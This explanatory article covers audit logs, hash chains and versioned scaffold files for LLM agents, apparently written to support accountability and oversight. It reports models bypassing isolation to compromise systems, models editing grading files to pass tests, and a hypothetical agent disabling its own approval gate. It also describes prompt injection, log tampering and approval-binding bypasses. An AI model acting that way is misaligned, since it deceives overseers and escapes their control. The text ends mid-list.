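# Append-only action logs and human-approved versions of an AI agent's scaffold

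## What problem do action logs and approved versions address?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as issuing refunds, editing files, sending messages or querying databases, often with nobody watching each step. When an action goes wrong, someone has to establish what happened and who is accountable. Two record-keeping practices help with this. An append-only action log records the agent's tool calls, messages, approvals and their results, and its interface lets programs add entries but not alter or delete them. Version control with human sign-off keeps every past wording of the agent's written instructions and requires a named person to approve each new version before the agent uses it.

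Accountants, aviation authorities and programmers developed the underlying ideas long before language models. A financial audit trail links each payment to a document and the person who authorised it, and bookkeepers correct a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the original in place. Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct an accident without relying on anyone's memory. Version control, which software teams use for source code, records each change with its author, its date and the text it replaced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), by Victor Ojewale and colleagues, applies audit trails to language models, but its ledger covers fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring, not an agent's tool use.

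### The parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with defined arguments, such as one that sends an email or writes a file. The model only produces text. A second program, the harness, assembles the model's input and carries out the model's tool calls. *SkVM* (2026) lists Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw among the widely used harnesses.

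A run begins with an event, such as a customer's message or a scheduled trigger. The harness combines the agent's identity, relevant memories, descriptions of its tools and skills, and the session history into a system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's input. The model then returns either an answer or a request for a tool call with its arguments. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches its step limit.

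The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does: instructions, skills, memory, tool definitions and settings. Its identity section describes who the agent is and whom it serves, its rules define what the agent may and may not do, and its skills are written procedures for particular tasks, such as handling a refund. Developers often keep these as plain text files. *Harness^2* (2026), for example, puts persona, guardrails, memory and skills in separate files, so any edit shows up as a line-by-line difference between two versions.

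The field does not use the word "harness" consistently. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credits a LangChain engineering series from early 2026 with popularising the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", in which the harness is everything except the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) also uses this wide sense, arguing that the running program keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents and the two do not stay separate. The narrower sense, which separates the harness from the scaffold, is more useful for questions of responsibility because different people may be responsible for each. For example, a shop can write its own refund skill and run it on a harness bought from a vendor.

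### Why the model alone does not explain what an agent does

In a hypothetical case, a shop runs a support agent that may refund up to 50 euros. On Monday, an edit to the agent's refund skill raises the limit to 500. On Thursday, the agent pays refunds of 20, 480 and 35 euros, and the shop asks who is accountable for the 480-euro refund.

An investigator who examined only the language model would miss Monday's edit, and experiments provide good evidence that such edits affect an agent's behavior. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) held the model and the harness fixed and changed only the skill file, from an old version to a newer one. They drew on public code repositories where maintainers had added rules, such as an instruction to run a particular command, and built 80 tasks to which the added rules applied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of the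 tasks with the old version and 81% with the new one. Devstral Small, an open model for coding agents, went from 44% to 80%.

These figures cover requests that needed the new rule, so they reveal little about how often an edit matters in ordinary traffic. The main test also gave the agent the whole skill, whereas real harnesses usually show the model a short description and load the rest only if the model requests it. Under that arrangement, the four agents in the study kept about half of the gain on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept all of it. The 62% figure also shows that the agent often did what the new rule required before anyone had written it, so an edit changes the probability of an action but doesn't guarantee it.

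Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, changed the skill library as a whole. They ran three combinations of model and harness, with and without skills, on spreadsheet tasks and questions about financial documents, for a total of 5,832 runs. Across their comparisons, the skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Some of the new failures occurred in runs where the agent never opened a skill. Tank and Nama attribute 14 of the 81 new failures on the document questions to the presence of skill descriptions in the prompt. They based this on reading the traces, not on a controlled test, and they ran each condition only once per task, so chance accounts for some of the changes in outcome. If they are right, an investigator needs to know every file in place during a run, including those the agent never opened.

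The harness itself affects how an agent performs and behaves. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile-development tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with the OpenCode harness and 12% with Cursor's, or roughly one task versus six. The comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls and compromised third-party systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted by CyberScoop, the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" under the harness and system prompt of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Gertler and colleagues warn against treating this as a general safety factor because the result is preliminary, comes from the developer and concerns a single evaluation.

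Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. The Decoder (2025) reported that the bot then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its existing review process for prompt changes. Grok was only writing replies, but a similar change to an agent with payment credentials could cause it to move money.

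### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when someone examining its conduct can tell whether it followed the rules and, if it broke one, who or what was responsible. A system has auditability if it creates, keeps and makes available enough reliable evidence for that examination. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The shop wants accountability for the 480 euros. Whether that is possible depends on the auditability it built in before Thursday, because auditing afterwards cannot recover a field that nobody recorded.

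Their main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, nearly follows from the definitions. Their account of what the evidence must contain is more substantial. They write the result of an audit as a verdict with five slots, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under examination, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the supporting record. If any slot is empty, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

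The slot for compliance can also have a third outcome, "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that appears in none of the recorded steps relevant to that policy, nobody can decide from the record whether the system complied, however many events the log holds. Suppose the shop required a supervisor's consent for any refund above 100 euros. A log with the amount, time and recipient of every payment, but no field for approvals, could not show whether the agent followed that rule.

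The framework's inventors acknowledge its limits. It handles rules that a machine can check, such as the one about supervisors, but has no method for a rule like "treat customers fairly". They also haven't done a complete audit of any deployed system. Their evidence comes from separate studies of different parts of the problem, all done with tools they built themselves.

### Audit records, debugging traces and live monitoring

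Most developers already collect traces, step-by-step records of a run that help them find faults. A trace can look much like an audit record, and the same software can carry both. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, proposes sending audit records through existing tracing infrastructure, with approvals and timestamps among their fields. But a developer reads a trace to repair the agent and can throw it away once the repair works, while an audit record has to satisfy someone who was not present and may have reason to distrust the developer.

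An auditor needs details that a developer can often do without. Nian and colleagues imagine a company's agent that queries customer records and later sends an email. A bare trace shows both steps. But suppose the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with altered wording, and a person approved the second attempt. If the record omits the block, the retry and the approval, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around one.

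The reader also needs assurance that nobody has rewritten the record. Log designers use techniques such as hash chains for this, where each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it. Many agents lack this protection. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine and found that most write to a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. When they attacked four such agents, they tampered with the log files of three.

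Live monitoring lets a person or a program step in before an agent causes harm, whereas an audit record helps answer questions that arise days or months later. Even good monitoring does not replace the record. Nian and colleagues argue that when a system blocks dangerous calls, someone will still want an explanation for each blocked call, a trace of each permitted one and the origin of any human override. One checkpoint can both monitor and record. Their example is Aegis, a program from the same research group that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and writes a signed record of the decision. In the group's own tests, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible because a model typically takes seconds to respond.

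### Which record answers which question

An investigator of the 480-euro refund has to find out what the agent did and which version of the agent did it. The action log records which tool the agent called, with what amount, at what time, and what came back. The scaffold's version history contains the text of the refund skill before and after Monday's change, and the name of whoever approved it. To connect the two, each run needs a manifest, which lists the model and the exact version of every scaffold part in use. Gertler and colleagues give the general reason, which is that attributing an action to an agent presupposes identifying the system that acted, and that system is the model together with what surrounds it.

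Neither record can replace the other. A log entry for a 480-euro payment does not show what limit the agent had been given. The skill file shows the limit but not the payment, and it doesn't prove what the agent did, since a skill only describes how to reach a goal. Pirch and colleagues point out that the model chooses its tool calls at run time, and that the same skill can lead to different calls when the context or the task differs. Skills also change quickly. Among the public skills with a revision history that Wang and colleagues collected, the median gap between consecutive versions was under three days, and 37.6% of the revisions bore the signature of an AI agent or a bot. By the time a complaint arrived, a shop that kept only the current file could easily have lost the text its agent had been using.

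### Change approval and action approval

People consent to an agent's conduct at two points, and investigators who confuse them can pursue the wrong person. Change approval is a person's recorded consent to a new version of a scaffold part. xAI's review of prompt changes was meant to provide it. Action approval is a person's recorded advance consent to one action or a defined batch of actions. Gertler and colleagues give the example of a research agent that may search and read on its own but needs the user's approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form.

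Approving a change means accepting a rule for future cases, none of which the approver may ever see. When someone approves a single action, they see the customer, the amount and perhaps the reason, but not necessarily the rule that sent them the request. A change can also remove action approvals altogether. Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool permission to write, and finally disables the approval that governed that tool. Each edit may look tolerable by itself, but after the last one nobody is asked to approve anything.

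In the shop's case, a manager signing Monday's edit would be change approval, and a supervisor releasing the 480 euros before they were sent on Thursday would be action approval. Either could exist without the other, so the investigator has to look for each separately.

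## What does an append-only action log record, and how does it show tampering?

An investigator can rely on an action log if its entries contain enough detail to reconstruct each action and if nobody could have altered them unnoticed. A tamper-proof log may still record only tool names, and a detailed log may be kept in an ordinary database that anyone with the administrator's password can rewrite.

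### What belongs in an entry

To explain the 480-euro refund, the shop needs nine pieces of information about it.

| Field | For the 480-euro refund | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | The copy of the support agent that handled the chat | Which of several running copies acted |
| Person served | The customer's account | Whether the person who asked for the money was entitled to it |
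| Manifest hash | A fingerprint of the list of scaffold parts in force | The link to the refund skill with the 500-euro limit |
| Tool | The refund function | Whether the agent moved money or only looked up an order |
| Full arguments | Amount, order number, receiving account | How much the agent tried to send, and where |
| Authorization | The rule or person that permitted the payment | Whether anyone consented, and to what |
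| Result | The payment provider's confirmation or error | Whether the money left |
| Time | Thursday afternoon, to the millisecond | Whether the refund came before or after another event |
| Correlation identifier | A number shared by all entries that stem from one request | The link to the customer's message and to other systems' records |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records much of the same information in eight groups of fields, but it records the call that the model proposed separately from the command that ran. If the model requested a refund of 48 euros and a faulty harness sent 480, a log with a single field for arguments would hide the fault. The paper leaves out the model's written reasoning because it varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging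 it.

The authorization field should hold the approver's name and the arguments the approver saw, or a hash of those arguments, so that an investigator can compare them with what the agent sent. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that records the approval of an agent's action before the action can go ahead. An early version tied each approval to a numbered attempt at the action, but not to the amount. When Arslan probed it, an agent waiting for approval of a payment of 100 could change the amount to 1,000,000, and the system applied the approval to the larger sum. Every entry was well formed, so an audit that checked each decision against its own recorded facts found nothing wrong. Arslan fixed this by binding the approval to the exact proposal, then found five ways around the fix and had to close those too.

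A tool call's full arguments often contain personal data, and designers disagree about where to keep them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (a standards body), proposes a common log format that requires only a hash of the arguments. With only the hash, an investigator could see that the agent called the refund tool but not how much it paid. The hash can confirm that a separately kept copy of the arguments is genuine, but it helps little if nobody kept one.

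Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a compromise in which the log contains hashes and basic details such as the tool's name, while the full content is stored beside it, encrypted with a different key for each event. The shop could then open three entries for an auditor and keep the other thousand closed. This protection depends on the auditor's cooperation, because all the event keys in a batch come from one batch key, and a court that obtained it could open every entry in the batch.

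Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, and a lookup in the structured log returned only that one. They wrote the queries themselves and caution that part of the improvement comes from the search method.

### Coverage, fidelity and undecidable rules

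Nian and colleagues measure a log's content in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of needed fields that the log preserves for an action, averaged over the actions that appear.

Suppose one log has entries for all three of the shop's refunds but records only the agent, tool and time for each. Its coverage is 100%, but its fidelity is 33% because it records three of the nine fields. A second log has complete entries for the refunds of 20 and 35 euros but none for the refund of 480 euros, so its fidelity is 100% and its coverage is 67%. The first log shows that the disputed 480-euro refund took place but not how large it was, while the second has no record of it.

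Both measures have weaknesses as targets. Fidelity counts every missing field equally, so omitting the sum paid lowers it no more than omitting the millisecond of payment. Coverage can't be calculated from the log alone, because it requires a count of all relevant actions, including any that were never logged.

Missing fields can do more damage than a percentage suggests, because they can leave a rule undecidable, as in the earlier example of a log with no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 states this formally. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and let S be the steps of the run that could help to decide it, such as payments and approvals. For each step s, let R(s) be the fields that the log preserves about that step. An auditor can decide the rule only if the fields preserved across all the steps together include everything in F:

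F ⊆ the union of R(s) over all s in S

If some field f in F is absent from R(s) for every step s, the union does not contain f, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable. This proves the result, which Nian and colleagues admit isn't deep. It follows almost at once from what it means for a rule to need a field. In practice, omitting one field affects every rule that uses it. Without a record of the person served, the shop can't check a limit on refunds per customer, a ban on refunds to staff or a requirement to pay only the original buyer.

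The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A log that recorded a supervisor's approval for the 20-euro refund but omitted the approval field for the 480-euro refund would satisfy it, because the field appears in at least one relevant step. The shop still could not tell whether anyone had approved the 480-euro refund. A designer can use the condition as a first test by listing the rules the agent must follow and checking that the entries have a field for everything those rules mention.

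### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed size, and the same data always produce the same value. In a hash chain, the logging program combines each new entry with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the current entry and h_(i-1) is the previous hash. Each hash depends on the one before, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

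In a toy version, H is (31 × previous hash + amount) mod 997, where "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997, and the first entry uses 0 as its previous hash. The last column shows what happens if someone later changes 480 to 48.

| Refund | Calculation | Hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 480 | 31 × 20 + 480 = 1,100 | 103 | 668 |
| 35 | 31 × 103 + 35 = 3,228 | 237 | 803 |

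If the forger edits only the amount, the log still contains the old hashes. A checking program that starts from 0 and repeats the calculation gets 668 where the log has 103, and reports a mismatch at the second entry. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* works this way. Each line of its log contains an event, the previous hash and a new hash over both, and a short program replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

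The toy function would be useless in practice, because a forger who changed 480 to 48 could also change 35 to 466 and get 237 again, which would leave the final hash unchanged. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Logs also need a fixed rule for writing an entry as bytes. Two programs may write the same fields in a different order, which produces different hashes and a false alarm, so Sharif's format and Agent Flight Recorder both prescribe one exact form.

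### Why someone else must hold a checkpoint

Anyone can compute a hash, because the function is public and needs no secret. A forger with write access to the whole log can therefore change 480 to 48, replace 103 with 668 and replace 237 with 803. The chain is then consistent, and a program that checks only the log will accept it.

A checkpoint closes this gap. Suppose the shop sent the latest hash, 237, to its accountant on Thursday evening. If the log's third hash is now 803, the log must have changed since then, though the checkpoint doesn't show which entry was altered. The checkpoint also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. The chain alone can't do this, because if someone removes the 35-euro refund, the remaining hashes, 20 and 103, still form a valid chain.

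Bindschaedler and colleagues tested several kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 simulated events, at ten positions for each kind. With a plain hash chain, their checking program found nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last entry because their format stores each entry's hash in the next entry. When the recorder also sealed events in batches, the program caught all ten edits and all ten deletions. The plain chain exposed tampering at earlier entries only because the simulated forger left the later hashes in place. An intruder who recalculated them would have gone undetected.

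The test also included forks, in which the log's keeper continues one log in two ways and shows each party a different version. Both versions are internally consistent, so the program detected no forks until the recorder published checkpoints on a public blockchain.

A checkpoint protects only what came before it. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes this limit for a machine that an attacker eventually takes over completely. Its method protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from that one by a one-way calculation, and then erases the old key. An intruder who seizes the current key cannot recover earlier keys to forge earlier entries, but can write whatever they like from then on.

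The frequency of checkpoints determines how much recent history an intruder could rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the exposed period at 100 seconds for a log with one event per second and one checkpoint per 100 events. They estimate that publishing these checkpoints would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work on a live test network but assumed the fees and exchange rate.

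Most organisations would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when the parties agree on one in advance. A public blockchain helps when two organisations are in dispute and have no neutral party they both trust. The paper argues for this comparison but does not test its system against the alternatives.

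### Signatures, Merkle trees and write-once storage

A digital signature ties a log to the holder of a key. The logging program signs an entry or a checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who changed the final hash to 803 could not sign it without the private key. The key's rightful holder could, and Arslan lists this among the attacks that Janus does not stop. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) likewise warns that in *NovaFabric*, which seals the record of a whole agent run as evidence, no later check would detect a false record signed by the key's custodian. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log cannot show that it was intact before it was signed.

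A Merkle tree shortens the proof that an entry belongs to a log. To prove that the 480-euro entry belongs to a chain ending in 237, the shop must hand over every later entry so that the checker can recalculate the rest of the chain. This is slow for a log with millions of entries, and it exposes other customers' business. In a Merkle tree, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

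To prove that one entry is in the tree, the shop supplies that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker combines them step by step and compares the result with a root already stored elsewhere. A log of eight entries requires three neighbouring hashes, a thousand entries about ten, and a million about twenty. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

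Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this approach for logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). *Right to History* (2026), which applies it to agents, cites their result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only 3 kilobytes. A related proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof.

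Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting an entry, while a hash chain only reveals that an entry was changed. If the shop's own administrator can switch off the restriction, a customer has little reason to trust it.

Nian and colleagues rank these protections on a four-level scale. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link connects them. Level 2 adds the hash chain. At level 3, entries or batches of entries carry signatures, so an outsider can check them without relying on the original system. Aegis, the tool-call checkpoint described earlier, reaches level 3 because it signs and chains its entries.

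The scale is useful for describing a log's format, but it is a poor guide to whose tampering the log would reveal, because it ignores who holds the signing key and whether an outsider has a checkpoint. A shop that signs its own log is at level 3 and can still rewrite the log and sign it again. If it instead keeps an unsigned chain and sends each day's final hash to its accountant, it is only at level 2, but the accountant could tell if it rewrote last week's entries.

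### Who writes the entry

The simplest way to keep a log is to instruct the model to write it. The entries are then the model's own account of its actions, which may omit or misstate something. An instruction hidden in a customer's email could also change what the model writes. Arslan therefore treats the reasons a model gives for a decision as a statement by the agent, which Janus stores without guaranteeing that it is true.

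The harness is a better source for the log because it carries out the tool calls. It can record every call it makes, along with the manifest and the conversation that led to the call. But it usually runs on the same machine as the agent's tools, and a tool with file access may be able to overwrite the log, as Pirch and colleagues did in their attacks. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) uses a small component inside the agent's program to intercept each call and send it to a separate service, which checks and records it. This requires little change to existing agents, and the system supports 14 agent frameworks. It offers no protection if the agent reaches a tool by a route the component doesn't cover.

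A gateway is a separate program that all tool calls must pass through. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places one between agents and their tool servers. For each call, the gateway receives the identities of the agent and user, the tool and the arguments. It applies the access rules and logs the call with the decision and a correlation identifier. The agent cannot edit this log if it has no access to the gateway's storage and no other way to reach the tools. However, the gateway receives only the call, not the documents the model read beforehand. An organization that also wants a record of those documents needs a harness log as well, with the correlation identifier to match the two logs.

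*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta divided into several programs that share one append-only log. Each program may add only certain types of entry. A "driver" calls the model and adds the action it proposes. One or more "voters" check the proposal and add votes, a "decider" counts them and adds a decision to proceed or stop, and an "executor" carries out the action and adds the result. The executor is the part most exposed to manipulation because it runs code written by the model, and it has no permission to add votes or decisions.

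The executor could still report false results. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that if the executor carried out a harmful action that altered its own program, the log might no longer match what happened in the outside world. Anyone investigating the refund should compare the result field with the payment provider's records.

An accurate log can also preserve a wrong value. In one of Arslan's tests, Arslan wrote a loan application for 40,000 euros, but an instruction hidden in it led the model to extract 4,000. Every check then used the smaller figure. The log correctly recorded what the model had declared, so a reviewer could detect the error only by consulting the original application.

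### Recording before or after the effect

If the harness makes a payment before logging it, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no entry. Logging first means the same crash may leave an entry with no payment, which is much easier to investigate because the investigator knows from the entry what to look for. Logging first requires two entries per action, one for the intention before the call and one for the result after it.

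In LogAct, the executor may not act until the intention and the required votes are safely in the log. If the executor crashes, it adds a special entry when it restarts, and the model proposes steps to find out how far the interrupted action got. Those steps go through the same voting as any other action. Balakrishnan and colleagues caution that this recovery depends on the model's judgement and cannot guarantee a clean result.

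Janus, which Arslan built so that an outsider could check it, follows a similar rule. It holds an action until the decision permitting it, including the grounds, is in a signed hash chain and would survive a crash. An auditor with the log and one public key can then recalculate every decision without running the model again. How strictly Janus enforces the rule depends on how the agent connects to it. If Janus sits between the agent and the tool servers, it blocks refused calls before they reach the tool. If developers build Janus into the agent's own program, that program carries out the action and could ignore a refusal.

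Arslan tested this by killing the program at awkward moments. In one 72-hour test, he interrupted and restarted the log writer 81,033 times and found no damage to the log's integrity. All the tests ran on a single laptop. Janus may also deliver an action twice after a crash, so a payment provider would have to recognise the repeat.

A second test used 50 invented loan applications and a lending limit of 5,000 euros. When the model's instructions included the limit, it rejected every application that exceeded it, leaving none for Janus to block. When only the external rules contained the limit, the model approved six loans above it. An ordinary agent paid out all six, while the agent with Janus paid none. Arslan points out that a three-line check of the amount would have done the same. Janus added evidence by keeping a signed record of the model's reasons and of why it refused each loan. This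 test used the built-in version, which relies on the agent's program to follow Janus's decisions.

The main objection to recording first is that the agent stops if the log fails. Arslan quotes the opposite principle from NovaFabric, that recording "must never stall or fail the agent". The right choice depends on the action. It makes sense for the shop to hold payments until their entries are safe, because an unexplained refund may be impossible to resolve and a delay is only a nuisance. The shop has much less reason to delay an agent that is only looking up a delivery date.

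### What logging costs

Published timings cover different amounts of work. The figures for *AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library, cover little more than adding entries to a hash chain, while those for Aegis and Janus include the checks that decide whether an action may proceed. A microsecond (µs) is a thousandth of a millisecond (ms).

| System | Work included | Set-up | Typical time | Slower cases |
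|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Adding one hash-chained entry | 10,000 events on one 2.8 GHz processor core | 22.4 µs (best of repeated runs) | Not given |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Structured entry, hash chain, Merkle tree and signed checkpoints | 10,000 simulated events, 30 runs, one Apple computer | 47.6 µs median | 30 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Aegis | Interception, network request, content scan and policy check | 1,000 consecutive calls, local installation | 8.3 ms median | 14.7 ms at the 95th percentile |
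| Janus | Proposal, checks, safe storage of the decision and commitment | One action at a time, empty log, one laptop | 5.4 ms median | 65.9 ms median with 256 actions at once |

The hash chain itself adds little overhead. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, logging without protection took 20.3 microseconds per event, so the full system added about 27 microseconds. It also raised storage from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The 30-millisecond cases arise when the program closes a batch of 100 events and signs a checkpoint, which it could do in the background. On 38 events from real coding agents, the system added about 14 microseconds.

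Checking an action takes longer than recording it. Yuan and colleagues measured Aegis on a local installation, and a gateway in another data centre would add network delay. When Aegis refers a call to a person, the agent waits for up to five minutes. Checks that use a second model are also slow. In LogAct, adding a rule-based voter and a model-based voter increased the running time on a set of security tests by 82%. The log itself was small, with a 30-second programming task producing only about 80 kilobytes, most of it the system prompt.

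Large operators need significant storage for their logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that at 512 bytes per event, a run with a thousand events produces about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte, not counting the documents and tool results the entries refer to.

Collecting logs from many machines can be a bottleneck too. Seyedkazemi Ardebili sent records from 314 machines to a central NovaFabric service. The service lost no records, but it accepted at most 61.6 requests per second, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 26.8 seconds. An agent that had to record every action in such a service before acting would spend much of its time waiting, so an operator who wants actions recorded first needs to test the log under the full load of all its agents.

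## Why store identity, rules and skills separately?

Splitting an agent's scaffold into files lets people at a shop change a refund procedure without touching the agent's identity or rules. It also helps an investigator identify which part changed. The shop could still have a version history if it kept the whole scaffold in one long prompt.

### The usual files and who can write to them

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* documents a layout that several agents shared in 2026. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists nearly the same files for NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw agents in a sandbox. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* uses the same file names for the Hermes agent.

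| File | Contents | When the model reads it | Usual writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session | The owner, and the agent if permissions allow |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules and priorities | Every session | The owner and the agent |
| SKILL.md, one per skill | A procedure for one kind of task | When a task calls for it | The owner, outside authors and the agent |
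| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Private sessions with the owner | Mostly the agent |
| Daily notes | A running record of each day | Recent notes at the start, older ones on request | Mostly the agent |

Separate files alone do not stop an agent from rewriting its own rules. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, reprint the default files of the OpenClaw version they tested. Those files instruct the agent to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill when it learns a lesson, and let it commit its own changes without asking. The only safeguard for SOUL.md is a request, "If you change this file, tell the user". An operator who wants to enforce the separation therefore has to set file permissions too.

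OpenClaw recommends backing up the folder with Git, a version-control program. Its example saves every changed file at once under the message "Update memory". This works as a backup, but it puts a new rule and a diary note in the same entry, and nobody has to approve either.

moo-agent's *Running an Autonomous Agent* describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that plays a character in a text-based online world. A person writes SOUL.md, and the program never modifies it while running. When the model proposes a new rule or note, the program appends it to a second file, SOUL.patch.md. Some rules are fixed triggers, which send a command whenever a line of game text matches a pattern, without consulting the model. The program loads the triggers from SOUL.md first, so they win if a learned trigger matches the same line. A learned trigger can still add behaviour that SOUL.md never mentions.

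Deleting SOUL.patch.md removes everything the agent has learned but leaves its character intact. It also destroys the evidence of that learning, so an operator who may have to explain the agent's past actions should archive the file first.

### Owners, rates of change and small diffs

Separate files let the shop give each part its own owner. The finance manager can control refund limits while the support team maintains procedures. Ownership matters especially for skills that a developer copies from elsewhere. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,462 skills in public code repositories to versions in a central registry. Developers never changed 53% of the skills after copying them, and 40% of those unchanged copies missed at least one later update to the original. A local copy protects the shop from an outsider's unreviewed edits, but someone has to decide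 whether to adopt the outsider's corrections.

The parts also change at different rates. Memory may change several times a day, skills less often, and identity hardly ever. Gao and colleagues found that developers had updated 59% of 16,244 software-engineering skills at least once within a year. They excluded the most heavily rewritten tenth of the locally written skills that changed, and half of the rest differed by at most 34 added and removed lines between their first and last versions. A reviewer can read a change of that size in a few minutes.

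Small changes can still add up to a confusing file. Gao and colleagues counted about six additions for every removal in a sample of 256 locally written skills. A reviewer who sees only the new lines may not notice that an older paragraph contradicts them.

Storing them separately also makes failures easier to diagnose. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it lacks a procedure, even with adequate information, or because it follows a correct procedure with stale information. If the shop stores procedures and memory together, it cannot easily tell from its records which fault occurred.

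### Learning without gaining authority

The shop in the running example kept its refund limit in a skill, so anyone improving the procedure could also raise that limit. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the agent's authority in a small frozen file instead. The file contains the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and a ceiling on what it may do, and anyone can recompute the file's hash when the agent starts. Skills, memory and even the model's weights stay outside the file and can change freely.

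Before any action runs, a gate compares it with the ceiling. The gate classifies the action by its effect, such as reading a secret or altering a test, and ignores the agent's label for it. The gate must also check combinations of actions. An agent might be allowed to read secrets and send network messages, but the gate should still refuse a program that sends a secret out. Tightening the ceiling needs no signature, but the operator must sign each specific change that grants a new power, and the new file has a new hash.

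Their main theorem limits the probability that an agent exceeds its authority during a run:

P(some executed action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term, δ_A, is the probability that the gate underestimates an action's effect. The second is the probability that something bypasses the gate, and the third is the probability that someone substitutes a different frozen file without changing the hash. The gate admits an action only if its estimated effect is within the ceiling, so if the estimate covers everything the action does, the real effect is within the ceiling too. The real effect can therefore exceed the ceiling only if at least one of the three failures occurs, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the three terms. The bound does not depend on what the agent has learned, as long as the agent cannot write to the frozen file, the signatures or the gate.

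This leaves δ_A as the hard problem. Qin and colleagues attacked their gate with 32 disguised actions. A filter based on names let through 75%, a version that resolved the real file path let through 25%, and a version that also traced which file the program opened let through none. These tests used a structured file system, and they acknowledge that arbitrary programs cannot be checked reliably in general.

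They also gave two small open models coding tasks and repeatedly pressured them to pass a test. Without the gate, one model tried to edit the grading file in 27% of runs and the other in 31%. With the gate, no such edits went through. Refund limits should be easier to enforce, because the payment tool receives the amount as a number. If the shop had kept its limit in a frozen file, Monday's skill edit might still have led the agent to request a payment of 480 euros, but the gate would have refused it.

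### How a manifest identifies a version

The harness can create a manifest in four steps:

1. At the start of a run, it hashes each scaffold file that it loads.
2. It lists those hashes with the versions of the model, the harness and the tools.
3. It hashes the list, which gives the manifest hash.
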